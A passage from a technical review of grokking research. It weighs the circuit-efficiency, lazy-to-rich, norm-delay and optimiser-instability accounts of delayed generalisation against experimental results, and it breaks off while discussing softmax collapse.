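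In the comments on the forum post announcing *Explaining grokking through circuit efficiency*, a co-author conceded that the simulation's power law between norm and logit had failed as a guess about real networks: "basically every piece of evidence we got seemed to falsify that hypothesis". One possible reason, the co-author said, is that a network trained on random labels may memorise differently from one that is on its way to grokking, in which case the measurements would not describe the relevant circuit. The first prediction still holds in direction, since memorising takes more weight as the training set grows and generalising doesn't, but the simulation's formulas should not be used to calculate the outcome of a real run.

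### Ungrokking

If the theory is right, a network that has grokked should lose the rule when enough training data is removed, because memorising the remaining examples then takes less weight than the rule does. Varma and colleagues call this ungrokking. They tested it by training networks on the full addition table, then continued training them on a small part of it.

When the training subset was below a certain size, test accuracy fell from 100% to nearly zero, while training accuracy stayed perfect. The change was sharp, which matched the second prediction. The third prediction was that the strength of weight decay would not affect the final accuracy, and the curves for different strengths overlapped almost perfectly. On nine other tasks, the networks again lost test accuracy when trained on small subsets, and for most of the datasets the threshold did not depend on weight decay.

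Networks often lose an old skill when they train on something new, which is known as catastrophic forgetting. Here, the networks had already trained on every remaining example, with the same answers. They forgot the rule only because they had less data to fit. In the forum discussion, the author added that grokked networks kept the rule when the dataset did not change, even though the team often trained them for much longer than they had taken to grok.

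Ungrokking is the best evidence for the theory, because most other explanations of grokking give no reason to expect it. If the delay is the time a network needs to find good features, a network that already has them should keep them. A commenter asked whether rival theories could have made the same four predictions, and the author replied that accounts based on large starting weights or on optimiser instability make no prediction about ungrokking. The commenter thought a theory should lose credit for making no prediction. That seems too harsh for an account meant only to explain the delay, but an explanation of why networks switch circuits at all should cover switches in both directions.

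### Semi-grokking

Near the critical dataset size, the two circuits need about the same amount of weight. The network might then use one of them alone or a mixture of both. With a mixture, test accuracy rises late but stops partway, which Varma and colleagues call semi-grokking.

They trained networks from random starting weights on 20 dataset sizes between 1,500 and 2,050 pairs, slightly above their estimate of the critical size, with ten seeds per size. Of the 200 runs, at least 6 clearly ended in semi-grokking, one of them with a test accuracy of 83%. Many others stayed at a middling accuracy for a time before generalising fully. In one run with 1,532 pairs, test accuracy rose to about 55% after 8 million epochs, stayed there for another 10 million, then climbed to 100% as the weight norm suddenly dropped. They guess that training had found a more efficient generalising circuit that took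 longer to learn.

Semi-grokking is weaker support for the theory than ungrokking. The team says the theory does not strictly imply semi-grokking, so runs with only full success or full failure would also have been compatible with it. The result does count against the simplest version of the cost formula, in which κ is the number of layers and any network with two or more layers should rely entirely on its most efficient circuit.

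Huang, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Unified View of Grokking, Double Descent and Emergent Abilities*, saw semi-grokking on the same task in smaller transformers. They also found that the critical size depends on the network's width: a transformer of width 64 reached near-perfect test accuracy with about 3,000 pairs, while one of width 32 needed about 4,000. The derivation of the critical dataset size does not include width, so the theory needs an addition, presumably that the relative amount of weight the two circuits need changes with width. The result fits what the author expected in the forum discussion, which was that larger networks would behave in much the same way but with a different critical size.

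Huang and colleagues report semi-grokking over a range of about 1,000 pairs for every model width. However, their main curves average 11 seeds, so an average accuracy of 50% could come from runs that each ended near 0% or 100%. They do show a single semi-grokking run, but variation between seeds may account for part of the range.

### The cheaper circuit is not always the one training finds

The outcome depends on a network's starting weights as well as on how much weight each circuit needs. In Varma and colleagues' experiments, a network that started from random weights reached about 70% test accuracy with roughly 2,000 pairs. Networks that had already grokked fell to the same accuracy only when the team cut their data to between 800 and 1,000 pairs. The team concludes that the critical dataset size is "an oversimplified concept", because the starting weights and the course of training affect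 which circuits a network finds.

A further check supports this. On small datasets, networks that started from a grokked solution always ended with a lower training loss than networks that started from random weights. The randomly started networks had therefore not found the best available solution.

The learning rate can also determine whether a network generalises or memorises. In *Provable Scaling Laws of Feature Emergence from Learning Dynamics of Grokking*, Tian (2025) trained two-layer networks on 20% of the addition table modulo 127. With Adam at a learning rate of 0.001 or 0.002, the networks learned the waves that solve the task, but at 0.005 they memorised the same data. In Tian's analysis, both kinds of solution can exist near the boundary, and a large learning rate carries the network out of the region that leads to the generalising one. A higher learning rate does not change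 the size of a given set of weights, so differences in efficiency cannot explain this result.

Tian presents the analysis as a foundation for the efficiency theory, and it supports part of that theory. For addition modulo M, a network can represent the rule with 2M − 2 neurons, whereas memorising needs one neuron for each of the M² pairs. When M is 113, that is 224 neurons against 12,769. This compares numbers of neurons, not weight norms, but both measures favour the rule. Tian also proves that a number of random examples proportional to M log M is enough to keep the generalising solutions stable. The share of the table that a network needs therefore shrinks as M grows, and in experiments the boundary closely followed this pattern.

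Other studies have also found a threshold in dataset size. In *Critical Data Size of Language Models from a Grokking Perspective* (2024), networks trained on 1,500 modular additions did not reach 50% test accuracy. Just past the threshold, networks took about 3,500 steps to generalise, and with more data they took only 500. Memorisation time hardly changed. These results fit the efficiency theory, but they also fit any theory in which too few examples fail to determine the rule. Ungrokking is more informative, because the network has already learned the rule when the dataset is reduced.

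### Does the strength of weight decay matter after all?

*Quantifying the Memorization-to-Generalization Transition* later swept 384 settings, and its results seem to conflict with the prediction that weight decay strength does not change the critical size. Fewer than 60% of runs generalised with a weight decay of 0.1, but nearly all did with 1.0 or more. The paper conjectures that below about 1.0, the memorising solution is stable, so a network keeps it however long it trains.

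Every run in the sweep stopped at 150,000 steps, so the results can't distinguish networks that would never generalise from those that needed more time. Slowness is a plausible explanation, because in the sweep's own formula the time to generalise is proportional to the decay strength to the power −0.64. A run with a decay of 0.1 therefore takes about 4.4 times as long as one with 1.0, and a network that needed more than 34,000 steps at 1.0 would not generalise within the limit at 0.1. Varma and colleagues' semi-grokking runs, by contrast, lasted for millions of epochs. Their ungrokking test also avoids much of the problem, because its networks start with the generalising circuit already formed.

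A simple but slow test of the conjecture would be to extend training to several million steps for the settings that failed at a decay of 0.1. If the efficiency theory is right, those with enough data should eventually generalise.

### Grokking without weight decay

Varma and colleagues say the biggest limitation of their explanation is that it relies on weight decay. The network in Power and colleagues' best-known run grokked without weight decay. If nothing penalises large weights, it is unclear why a network would replace one circuit with another that needs less weight.

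They reply that gradient descent probably has a similar bias of its own. Earlier theoretical work had found that, even without a penalty, gradient descent favours some solutions that fit the data over others. If this bias also favours the generalising circuit, the speed of the switch would depend on the sum of its effect and that of weight decay. Grokking would then take longer with weaker decay but would still happen with none, which matches what researchers see. The explanation is reasonable but untested. The bias needs to be measured separately, since otherwise any case of grokking without weight decay could be attributed to it.

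The weight norm offers a more specific test, because the theory suggests it should fall as the circuit that needs less weight takes over. In all 14 delayed runs with weight decay that *Quantifying the Memorization-to-Generalization Transition* tracked, the norm was lower at generalisation than when the network had just memorised, with a median ratio of 0.42. Without weight decay, the norm can rise as the network generalises. *Two Speeds of Learning* (2026) cites experiments where this happened, by Kumar and colleagues on modular addition and by Golechha on images of digits. So generalisation does not require a smaller norm. The theory could still be right about these runs if the generalising circuit gave larger logits for the same norm and the whole network was growing. Testing that would require measuring efficiency, as Varma and colleagues did, and not just the norm.

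Singh, Belilovsky and Aljundi (2025), in *When Data Falls Short*, challenge both the role of weight decay and the critical dataset size. They trained a "teacher" transformer on addition and subtraction modulo 113 until it grokked. They then trained a "student" on the same operations modulo 107, partly on the correct answers and partly on the teacher's output probabilities, a method called knowledge distillation. With 20% of the table and no teacher, the student had not generalised after 30,000 iterations, with or without weight decay. With the teacher, it generalised quickly, even without weight decay and while its norm was rising. They conclude that neither weight decay nor a shrinking norm is a primary cause of grokking.

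The experiment shows that a network can learn the rule without pressure to shrink its weights. It is weaker evidence about networks that have to find the rule from labels alone, because the teacher has already learned addition and its probabilities can carry some information about the rule. It is also unclear whether the student's dataset was below the critical size. Twenty percent of the table modulo 107 is about 2,290 pairs, more than Varma and colleagues used in any of their semi-grokking runs, many of which eventually generalised. Singh and colleagues define the threshold by whether ordinary training succeeds in the time allowed, so a longer limit might well lower it.

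Networks can also lose a learned rule when their training data stays the same. In *Late-Stage Generalization Collapse in Grokking*, Prakash and Martin (2026) trained a network on 1,000 images of handwritten digits without weight decay. Test accuracy peaked after about a million steps and fell to roughly 50% by ten million, although the network still fitted its training data perfectly. They also saw a collapse on modular addition. They call this anti-grokking and note that it lies outside a theory that assumes weight decay. With a little weight decay, the collapse on digits was only slight, as expected if weight decay keeps a network on the generalising circuit. A full collapse with weight decay and an unchanged dataset would be much harder to explain.

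### Other roles for weight decay

Weight decay could help networks grok without favouring the circuit that needs less weight. According to *Grokking at the Edge of Numerical Stability* (2025), a network that has fitted its training data can keep lowering the loss just by scaling up its weights, which makes the logits larger but leaves the answers unchanged. Eventually the logits grow so large that rounding errors stop further learning. The paper argues that weight decay mainly prevents these two problems, giving the network time to learn the rule.

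This would explain why weight decay so reliably produces grokking, and why some networks grok without it if the arithmetic is more stable. It does not explain ungrokking, in which networks that already had the rule replaced it with memorised answers when they had less data to fit, even though weight decay limited their weights. The two accounts are compatible, since weight decay could both keep a network learning and influence which circuit it ends up with.

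*The Lifecycle of the Spectral Edge* (2026) concludes from a different experiment that weight decay compresses a network after grokking but does not drive generalisation. Switching off weight decay after a network had grokked a task of processing nested brackets lowered its accuracy by only 0.009. The network had already generalised by then, so this is a poor test of what weight decay did earlier. The efficiency theory does not predict a loss of accuracy here, because removing weight decay would not push the network back to memorising.

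Weight norm may also be the wrong measure for comparing solutions. Cullen, Estan-Ruiz and colleagues (2026), in *A Basin-Selection Perspective on Grokking via Singular Learning Theory*, rank solutions by the local learning coefficient, which is low when the weights can change in many ways with little effect on the loss. Under their theory, if training behaved like sampling from all good solutions, it would mostly end in regions with a low coefficient, because those regions contain more good solutions. They derive the coefficient for small networks whose neurons square their inputs, and describe grokking as a move from a memorising region with a high coefficient to a generalising one with a low coefficient. This ranking does not depend on weight norm. Testing which measure matters would require a task where the generalising solution has a larger norm but a lower coefficient than the memorising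 one.

### What the theory leaves out about the delay

The efficiency theory assumes that the generalising circuit grows slowly, without explaining why. In the simulation, the delay comes from the starting value of 0.005, which the team chose. Varma and colleagues say they have not explained why the circuit grows slowly or why the time to grok rises so steeply as the dataset shrinks. In *The Norm-Separation Delay Law*, Truong and colleagues similarly say that efficiency determines which solution the network ends up with, but that a separate theory has to explain how long the transition takes.

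Tian proposes that the slowness comes from the order in which the layers learn. In his two-layer networks, the output layer first fits the data using the hidden layer's random features. Until then, the hidden layer's gradient is not clear enough for it to learn features of its own. If he is right, memorisation is a step towards learning the rule as well as a competitor to it.

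## The delay as the time weights take to shrink and features to form

Tian's proposal is one of several explanations in which a network fits its training data quickly and then changes slowly until it generalises. The slow change is a fall in the weight norm in some versions and a change in the network's features in others. Features are the quantities the network computes from the input before combining them into an answer. Later theory partly merges the two versions, because under weight decay a network may have to change its features to shrink its weights.

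### Weights that start too large

*Towards Understanding Grokking* (2022), by Liu, Kitouni and colleagues, attributed the delay to how slowly a network forms good representations, the lists of numbers it uses to stand for input symbols. In *Omnigrok*, Liu and colleagues added the weight norm to this account.

Researchers trained networks at a fixed weight norm, rescaling the weights after every step, and recorded the training and test losses once training had settled. Plotted against the norm, the training loss was L-shaped, high for very small weights and then flat near zero. The test loss was U-shaped, with its lowest point around a norm w_c. Well above w_c, a network can fit its training data and still get the test data wrong.

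A network that starts there fits quickly and then has almost no gradient from the loss, so only weight decay moves it. If decay shrinks the norm at a rate γ, the norm after time t is w₀ × exp(−γt), where w₀ is its starting value. It reaches w_c when

t ≈ ln(w₀ / w_c) / γ.

Halving the weight decay should therefore double the delay. Liu and colleagues tested this on a small network trained to copy the outputs of another network, with starting weights twice the usual size. The time to 95% training accuracy did not depend on weight decay, while the time to 95% test accuracy was inversely proportional to it. With starting weights half the usual size, the network generalised quickly at every decay strength. For a transformer on modular addition, the inverse relation held over roughly two orders of magnitude.

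Liu and colleagues used the same idea to produce grokking on ordinary data. They cut a training set of handwritten digits from 60,000 images to 1,000 and enlarged the network's starting weights. A network with starting weights six times the usual size fitted 1,000 film reviews within about 100 steps and began to generalise around step 1,000. Another, trained on molecules with starting weights three times the usual size, grokked without any weight decay, which the formula cannot explain. They infer that training itself must have had some regularising effect in that case.

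In modular addition, the delay occurs without such enlargement. The norm rises while the network fits the data, peaks on the plateau and then falls below its starting value as the network generalises. Liu and colleagues attribute this to how the network represents the numbers. If the representations are random, the rest of the network has to handle on the order of p² separate cases, but if they lie in order along a line, it handles only about p. A norm that suits the random representations is therefore too large for the ordered ones. When they held a transformer's norm at 0.8 times its usual starting value, the delay almost disappeared.

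### Why the norm alone cannot be the cause

In *Dichotomy of Early and Late Phase Implicit Biases Can Provably Induce Grokking* (2023), Lyu, Jin and colleagues point out a gap in this explanation. In many ReLU networks, scaling all the weights leaves the answers unchanged, so the network can give the same answers at any norm. A small norm alone therefore can't make the answers right. The explanation also needs a reason why training from large weights leads to a poor solution first.

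Kumar, Bordelon and colleagues (2023), in *Grokking as the Transition from Lazy to Rich Training Dynamics*, offer an answer. If the weights w stay close to their starting values w₀, the output for an input x is approximately

f(w, x) ≈ f(w₀, x) + ∇f(w₀, x) · (w − w₀).

Here ∇f(w₀, x) lists how much the output would change per unit change in each weight. These values act as the features of the input, and they stay fixed at what the random starting weights give. Training of this kind is called lazy, and amounts to fitting a linear model on those features. In rich training, the weights move far enough for the features to adapt to the task.

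Large starting weights make a network lazy. Its output becomes very sensitive to small relative changes in the weights, so it can fit the data while the weights barely change. According to Kumar and colleagues, this is why Liu and colleagues found that the starting norm mattered. To separate the effect of laziness from that of the starting norm, Kumar and colleagues multiplied a network's output by a constant, which also increases the sensitivity but leaves the starting weights unchanged.

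In their main task, a network had to predict ½(β · x)² from x, a list of D numbers, where β is a hidden direction. A lazy network needs on the order of D² examples, but one that learns features needs only on the order of D. For 100 inputs, that is roughly 10,000 examples against 100, ignoring constants. With a number of examples in between, a lazy network can fit the training data but generalises only once its weights line up with β. A larger output constant lengthened the delay between the fall in training loss and the fall in test loss, and a small one removed it. Changing the constant also made grokking gradually vanish in the one-layer transformer that Nanda and colleagues had studied.

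Lazy training causes a delay only if the starting features suit the task badly, because otherwise the lazy solution already generalises. Kumar and colleagues measure how well the features suit the task by checking whether inputs with similar starting features also have similar correct answers. The delay also requires an intermediate amount of data. With very little, the network never generalises, and with a lot, the test loss falls along with the training loss.

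This account covers runs that the norm account cannot. In Kumar and colleagues' experiments on polynomials and modular arithmetic, for example, networks grokked without weight decay while their norms rose. The evidence is strongest for plain gradient descent, however, and Kumar and colleagues acknowledge that lazy and rich training are less well understood with adaptive optimisers.

### How weight decay ends the lazy phase

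Lyu and colleagues proved that, under certain conditions, weight decay moves a network from lazy to rich training at a predictable time. They start from weights α times a fixed vector, with α large and the decay strength λ small. While the network is lazy, its weights hardly change direction, but decay shrinks them in proportion to α × exp(−λt), where t is the number of steps times the learning rate. The output becomes less sensitive as they shrink. Near

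t = ln(α) / λ,

α × exp(−λt) has fallen to 1, and the network can no longer keep its fit with tiny relative changes to the weights. Its features then start to change.

Before the switch, the network behaves like the classifier with the largest margin on its starting features. The margin measures how clearly the least certain training example falls on the right side. After the switch, the network approaches a solution that meets the first-order conditions for the largest margin when the features can also change. *Toward Demystifying Grokking*, a set of slides by co-author Hu, places these two results at 0.999 and 1.001 times ln(α)/λ. The switch is this sharp in the limit of very large α.

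One test used 256 strings of 100,000 bits, with labels that depended on a weighted sum of three bits. The early solution spreads its weight over all the bits and needs on the order of 3 × 100,000 examples. The late solution concentrates its weight on a few bits and needs on the order of 3² × ln(100,000), or about 104, again ignoring constants. As expected, the model fitted the 256 strings quickly but generalised only late in training, in a sharp transition.

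Test accuracy can also fall late in training, which Lyu and colleagues call misgrokking. They built a dataset of 32 points for which only the early solution was right, and test accuracy reached 100% and later dropped to nearly 50%. So moving towards smaller weights helps only if the low-norm solution suits the data.

The third example is a 97 × 97 multiplication table with only 5% of its entries given. In the early phase the model fills every missing entry with zero, and in the late phase it finds the simple pattern behind the table. It fit the given entries in about 10 steps, but its test loss dropped only after about a million. With α = 10, a weight decay λ of 0.0001 and a learning rate of 0.1, ln(α)/λ corresponds to about 230,000 steps. This is within a factor of about four of the observed time, although the theorem assumes a much larger α.

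Musat (2025), in *The Geometry of Grokking*, proves that a network that has fitted its data moves among zero-loss solutions in the direction that lowers its norm, provided the learning rate and weight decay are vanishingly small. *A Theoretical Framework for Grokking* (2025) similarly derives a fast phase that ends at the lazy solution, followed by a slow drift towards the rich one.

The norm and feature accounts are connected because shrinking the weights can change the features. If a network scaled down all its weights uniformly, its outputs would shrink and it would no longer fit the training data. To keep the fit with a smaller norm, it needs a different combination of weights, which can compute different features. Weight decay drives this change, and the new features correct the test answers. Without weight decay, the delay must have another cause.

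### A formula for the delay

In *The Norm-Separation Delay Law*, Truong and colleagues reduce the delay to two quantities: how far the squared norm has to fall and how fast it falls. Write V_mem for the squared norm when the network has just fitted its training data, V_post for the squared norm after grokking, and r for the contraction rate, the fraction by which the squared norm shrinks per step. Their law is

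delay ∝ (1/r) × ln(V_mem / V_post).

The formula contains a logarithm because the squared norm shrinks exponentially. If each step multiplies the squared norm by (1 − r), after t steps it is about V_mem × exp(−rt). Setting this equal to V_post and solving for t gives the formula. Squaring the ratio of the norms only doubles its logarithm, so Liu and colleagues' earlier estimate has the same form. Truong and colleagues add upper and lower bounds that match up to a constant factor.

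With a learning rate of 0.001 and a weight decay of 1, each step multiplies every weight by 0.999 if nothing else acts on the weights. This multiplies the squared norm by 0.999², or about 0.998, so r is about 0.002. Truong and colleagues instead use a nominal rate of 0.001, the learning rate times the decay, because their proof replaces the factor of two with a looser bound. They measured a rate of about 0.00141 in training.

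In their experiments with different moduli, the average squared norm fell by a factor of 7.5 for addition modulo 127 and 28.5 for addition modulo 53. The formula then gives these delays in steps:

| Norm ratio (V_mem / V_post) | At the nominal rate, 0.001 | At the measured rate, 0.00141 | At the pure-decay rate, 0.002 | Observed delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7.5 | 2,015 | 1,430 | 1,007 | 585 |
| 28.5 | 3,350 | 2,380 | 1,675 | 2,086 |

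Truong and colleagues say that AdamW speeds up the contraction, because the rate of 0.00141 is 41% above 0.001. Compared with 0.002, however, the contraction is about 30% too slow. A simpler reading is that the gradient of the loss opposes weight decay, as it must for the network to keep fitting its training data.

### How well the formula fits

Truong and colleagues tested the law on 293 runs: 258 on modular addition, 20 on modular multiplication and 15 on sparse parity. The clearest support comes from varying the weight decay. All 40 runs with a weight decay between 0.1 and 1.0 generalised, and a linear fit against 1/decay accounted for 97% of the variation in the time they took.

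A stricter check multiplies each delay by the weight decay and divides by the logarithm of the norm ratio. With a learning rate of 0.001, the result should be 1,000 at the nominal rate and 500 at the pure-decay rate. The averages ranged from 625 at the weakest decay to 434 at the strongest, so the formula works fairly well over a tenfold range of decay, with a constant close to the pure-decay value.

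None of the runs with a decay of 0.01 or less generalised within 15,000 steps. This is weak evidence about the law, because the law predicts a delay of around 100,000 steps for a decay of 0.01 and a typical norm ratio. None of the ten runs with a decay of 5 generalised either, and Truong and colleagues argue that decay this strong prevents a network from reaching a high-norm fit.

The fit is weaker when the learning rate varies. The product of the learning rate and the time to generalise, which would be constant if the two were inversely proportional, rose sixfold, from 1.68 to 10.04, as the learning rate fell from 0.002 to 0.0001. A straight line in 1/(learning rate) still accounts for 92% of the variation, but its intercept is about −10,700 steps, and it gives a negative time at the highest learning rate. Truong and colleagues suggest that the learning rate also changes the norm at which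 the network fits its data. That is plausible, but the law would then need a second formula to predict that norm.

Across moduli, the paper reports a correlation of 0.91 between predicted and observed delays. But the observed delay varies far more than the logarithm, growing by a factor of 3.6 between the two rows of the table above while the logarithm grows by a factor of 1.7. The paper reports a slope of 1.08 for observed against predicted delay over the individual runs, but a line through their seven averages has a slope of about 2.2. The paper also says its predictions use the fitted contraction rate, but the printed values for the two rows, 1,004 and 1,679 steps, match a rate of 0.002 instead.

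Multiplication raises a similar problem. Its average delay modulo 97 was 3,320 steps, compared with 950 for addition. Truong and colleagues attribute the difference to multiplication's larger norm ratio, but the logarithm of that ratio is only about 20% larger, and the norm contracted slightly faster. Something the formula leaves out must account for most of the extra delay.

The law also implies no delay if the norm does not have to fall. The sparse parity runs are consistent with this, because they had no delay and their final squared norm was 1.6 to 2 times its value when the network fitted the data. They are also consistent with any account in which the network learns the rule directly.

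Other measurements also suggest that the speed of contraction affects the delay. *Quantifying the Memorization-to-Generalization Transition* found almost no relation between the norm at the time of fitting and the time of grokking in 14 runs (a rank correlation of 0.06), but runs whose norms fell faster grokked sooner. The paper conjectures that networks generalise when the norm has fallen to between 0.3 and 0.5 of its value at fitting. The squared norm would then have fallen by a factor of between 4 and 11, and if that factor varies so little, differences in the delay will come mostly from differences in speed.

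In *The Weight Norm Sets the Grokking Timescale*, networks generalised at nearly the same weight norm even when the share of data used for training doubled. Holding the norm above this value delayed generalisation but did not prevent it.

### What the law assumes

The derivation assumes that, near a solution that fits the data, the network's features are fixed and its output is linear in its weights. This is approximately true of very wide networks. The paper's sufficient condition calls for a width well above 2,000 in these settings, but the transformer's width was 128. Truong and colleagues reply that the condition is not strictly necessary, and that the squared norm followed an exponential curve almost perfectly.

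The close fit does not show that the output is linear, because weight decay shrinks weights exponentially whenever the gradient of the loss is small, whatever the network computes. It is also odd to assume that the features stay fixed at this stage of training. In the paper's own runs, the share of the network's output outside the main frequencies fell from about 12% to 0.25% at grokking, so the network's function had changed substantially.

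Lyu and colleagues' point about scaling also applies here. Uniform shrinkage could continue indefinitely without correcting any test answers, so a separate explanation is needed for what else changes in the network.

The formula is also limited because it needs the norm V_post, which is known only after the network has grokked. It therefore explains a delay only after the fact, unless V_post can be estimated in advance, as the team's forecasting method tries to do.

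### A proved delay in ridge regression

Much simpler models allow firmer results. Xu, Vardi and Safran (2026), in *To Grok Grokking*, study ridge regression, which is linear regression with a penalty on the squared weights. They prove that the model fits its training data early and that its test error stays high long afterwards before eventually becoming small.

A model with two weights shows the mechanism. Suppose the only training example has features (1, 0), the right answer is always 0, and both weights start at 3. The output on this example depends only on the first weight, so gradient descent quickly brings that weight close to zero. The second weight does not affect the training loss, so only weight decay shrinks it. Until that weight is also close to zero, the model is wrong on any test input whose second feature is not zero.

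When there are more weights (m) than examples (n), at least m − n directions in weight space are like the second weight. Each step multiplies the weights along these directions by (1 − ηλ), where η is the learning rate and λ the decay strength. The test error depends on the squares of these weights, so it shrinks at about twice the rate they do, as the squared norm does under pure decay.

For random features from a normal distribution, the theorem leads to explicit bounds. Let t₁ be the last step at which the training error is at least ε, and t₂ the first step at which the test error is at most ε. Then

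t₁ ≤ n × ln(14mν²/ε) / (2ηs)

t₂ ≥ ln((m − n)ν² / (8mε)) / (2.02ηλ),

where ν² is the variance of the starting weights and s measures how strongly the data constrain the weakest direction they cover. The decay strength appears only in the bound on t₂, so reducing it makes the delay as long as one likes. Larger starting weights lengthen the delay only logarithmically.

With the paper's default settings (100 examples, 1,000 weights, ν² = 1, a learning rate of 1, a decay of 0.0001 and ε = 0.01), t₂ is at least 12,000 steps. A standard estimate for random matrices puts s at about 0.47, which makes t₁ at most about 1,500 steps. Halving the decay would raise the bound on t₂ to 24,000 steps and leave the bound on t₁ unchanged. In the simulations, the measured times followed the bounds closely.

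In these simulations, a model counts as generalising once its test error falls below 0.01. This threshold is easy to meet because the true weights have a norm of 1 and the features are small, so a model that always outputs zero has a test error of about 0.001. The model therefore only has to lose its random starting weights to pass. On modular addition, a network that had done only that would be right about 1% of the time. The theorem allows stricter thresholds, but these require more data.

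Xu and colleagues also trained both layers of a small ReLU network to output zero, and the delay responded similarly to the settings. They leave open whether one can prove the full delay, from early fit to late generalisation, for a network that moves from lazy to rich training. Lyu and colleagues' theorem does not quite prove this, because a solution can meet the first-order conditions without being the best one.

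### Slow learning without weight decay

*Statistical Vignettes on the Grokking Phenomenon* proves that a delay can occur without weight decay. Each input has one core feature, equal to the label (+1 or −1) times a small number ε, and d noise features unrelated to the label. The model's output is a weighted sum of these features. Each noise feature has its own weight, but the core feature's weight is the product of two parameters, u and v. As in Varma and colleagues' simulation, this product grows slowly at first if both parameters start small.

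The noise weights adjust quickly and can bring training accuracy to a high level, since with few examples some noise features happen to correlate with the labels. Meanwhile, the core's share of the right output, θ = εuv, follows an S-shaped curve. If there are fewer noise features than examples, the time to reach a target test accuracy without weight decay is approximately

1/(2ερ) × ln[δ(1 − θ₀) / (θ₀(1 − δ))],

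where ρ = (n − d)/n, θ₀ is the starting value of θ, and δ is the value of θ needed for that accuracy. Time is again the number of steps times the learning rate.

With 400 examples, 360 noise features and ε = 0.01, the first factor is 500, and 95% test accuracy requires θ to reach about 0.83. If θ starts at 0.01, the formula gives a time of about 3,100. If it starts at 0.001, the time rises to about 4,250. A core feature ten times stronger cuts either time to a tenth.

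In this model, weight decay makes the delay longer. It shrinks u and v along with the noise weights, so a decay of 0.0001 raises the time from about 3,100 to about 3,900. At 0.001, the core never becomes strong enough and the model never reaches 95%. In the delay law, by contrast, stronger decay shortens the delay, unless it is too strong for the network to fit its data. The effect of weight decay on the speed of generalisation therefore depends on whether the slow step is removing unwanted weights or growing useful ones.

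When d is almost as large as n, the noise weights become so large that test accuracy stays low even after the core is mostly learned. Accuracy rises only when θ is very close to 1, and this further delay can be long.

Vedantam, Das and Lakshminarayanan (2026), in *On the Dynamics of Delayed Generalization in Linear Models*, find a delay in an even simpler model, a linear classifier with a bias, again without weight decay. The correct boundary passes through the origin, but training can push the bias away from zero if the examples nearest the boundary come mostly from one class. The bias then settles at a wrong value, while the weights keep growing roughly as the logarithm of the number of steps.

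The boundary's distance from the origin is the bias divided by the weight norm, so the error shrinks only as the weights grow. Halving the error requires squaring the number of steps, for example from about 1,000 to about 1,000,000. The model generalises here because its weight norm grows, so delayed generalisation doesn't always require a falling norm.

### What linear models imply for circuits

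A ridge regression model has one list of weights on fixed features, so it has no second mechanism to switch to, yet its test error still falls long after its training error. A late rise in test accuracy is therefore not enough to show that one circuit has replaced another. Showing that requires evidence from inside the network, such as Doshi and colleagues' finding that deleting some neurons removed the rule and deleting others removed the memorised labels.

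The model in *Statistical Vignettes* is less neutral, because its core and noise parts are deliberately modelled on the sparse and dense subnetworks of Merrill and colleagues. But it does suggest that the dense part can hold the sparse part back. Once the noise weights have adjusted, only a fraction ρ of the original error remains to drive the core. With 360 noise features and 400 examples, the core grows at a tenth of the speed it would have without them. If there are more noise features than examples, they can fit every label, and without weight decay the core may stop growing before it is useful. Fitting the data can therefore slow the learning of a rule in principle, but nobody has measured the effect in Merrill and colleagues' networks.

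Something like ungrokking also occurs in ridge regression, where the final weights depend only on the data and the decay strength. If one removed examples and continued training, weight decay would gradually erase whatever the model had learned from those examples alone. A network could therefore lose an ability through weight decay even without a rival circuit.

Two of Varma and colleagues' observations do not fit this simpler picture. Ungrokking had a sharp threshold, but a ridge regression model would get worse gradually. A network's starting weights also affected which solution it ended with, whereas ridge regression has only one solution for each dataset and decay strength.

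## Optimiser instability as the trigger

Thilak and colleagues link generalisation to sudden jumps in the weights, whereas in the accounts so far the weights change slowly and steadily until the network generalises. They trained networks with Adam and no weight decay, and found that the training loss could spike long after the networks had fitted their data. Test accuracy tended to rise at about the same time. They call the cycle around each spike a slingshot.

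### The slingshot cycle

Some time after the network gets every training example right, the weights in its last layer, which turns features into logits, start to grow quickly. The training loss is close to zero, and the features hardly change. Then the curvature of the loss (how fast its slope changes as the weights move) rises sharply, the network gets some training examples wrong, and the loss spikes. The features now change quickly, and the norm of the last-layer weights levels off. Later the norm starts growing again, and a single run usually goes through several cycles.

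In Thilak and colleagues' division run, test accuracy began to rise only after step 100,000. Liu, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *Grokking or Glitching?*, trained a network on the same task, and its test accuracy climbed in stages, one at each spike, until it reached 100% after 500,000 steps.

Thilak and colleagues also measured how far the weights had turned from their starting direction. The layers before the last one turned well away from it in runs with slingshots but stayed close in runs without them. This would fit the lazy-to-rich account if a spike, rather than weight decay, ended the lazy phase.

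### The role of Adam's epsilon

After a network fits its data, the gradients can become so small that ε, the tiny constant in Adam's denominator, affects the step size.

Thilak and colleagues illustrate this with a quadratic loss and a simplified optimiser without running averages. For a single weight x, with loss ½ax² and learning rate μ, the gradient is ax, and one step gives

new x = x × (1 − μa / (a|x| + ε)).

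The weight moves closer to the minimum from every starting point only if the curvature a is below 2ε/μ. With a learning rate μ of 0.001 and the default ε of 10⁻⁸, that limit is 0.00002. Raising ε to 10⁻⁵ increases the limit to 0.02. For plain gradient descent at the same learning rate, the limit is 2,000.

Above the limit, the weight keeps jumping across the minimum in steps no larger than the learning rate. The analysis explains why Adam might not settle, but such small jumps around a bowl-shaped minimum don't produce a large loss spike. Thilak and colleagues say they lack a satisfactory theory of the full cycle.

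On the division task, the network went through more slingshots and generalised earlier when ε was smaller. With the largest value tested, 10⁻⁵, it had no slingshots and showed no sign of generalising after 500,000 updates.

This is weaker evidence for slingshots than it looks, because ε changes every late update, not just those during the spikes. If a weight's gradient stays at 10⁻⁹, Adam moves it by about 9% of the learning rate when ε is 10⁻⁸, but only 0.01% when ε is 10⁻⁵. The network may have failed to generalise because it had almost stopped learning. *Grokking at the Edge of Numerical Stability* reports cases where a large ε stopped learning in this way.

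The same problem affects Thilak and colleagues' test of stochastic gradient descent with momentum, which ran for 1.5 million steps at three learning rates and produced neither slingshots nor generalisation. Without Adam's rescaling, the steps shrink along with the gradients, so the network may again have stopped learning.

### Softmax collapse

*Grokking at the Edge of Numerical Stability* attributes the end of learning to rounding errors. Networks usually train in float32, a 32-bit number format in which adding anything below about 6 × 10⁻⁸ to 1 gives exactly 1. Standard software subtracts the largest logit from every logit before computing the softmax, so a confident correct answer contributes exactly 1 to the softmax sum. If the wrong answers together contribute too little, the computed sum is also 1 and the loss is exactly zero, which the paper calls softmax collapse.

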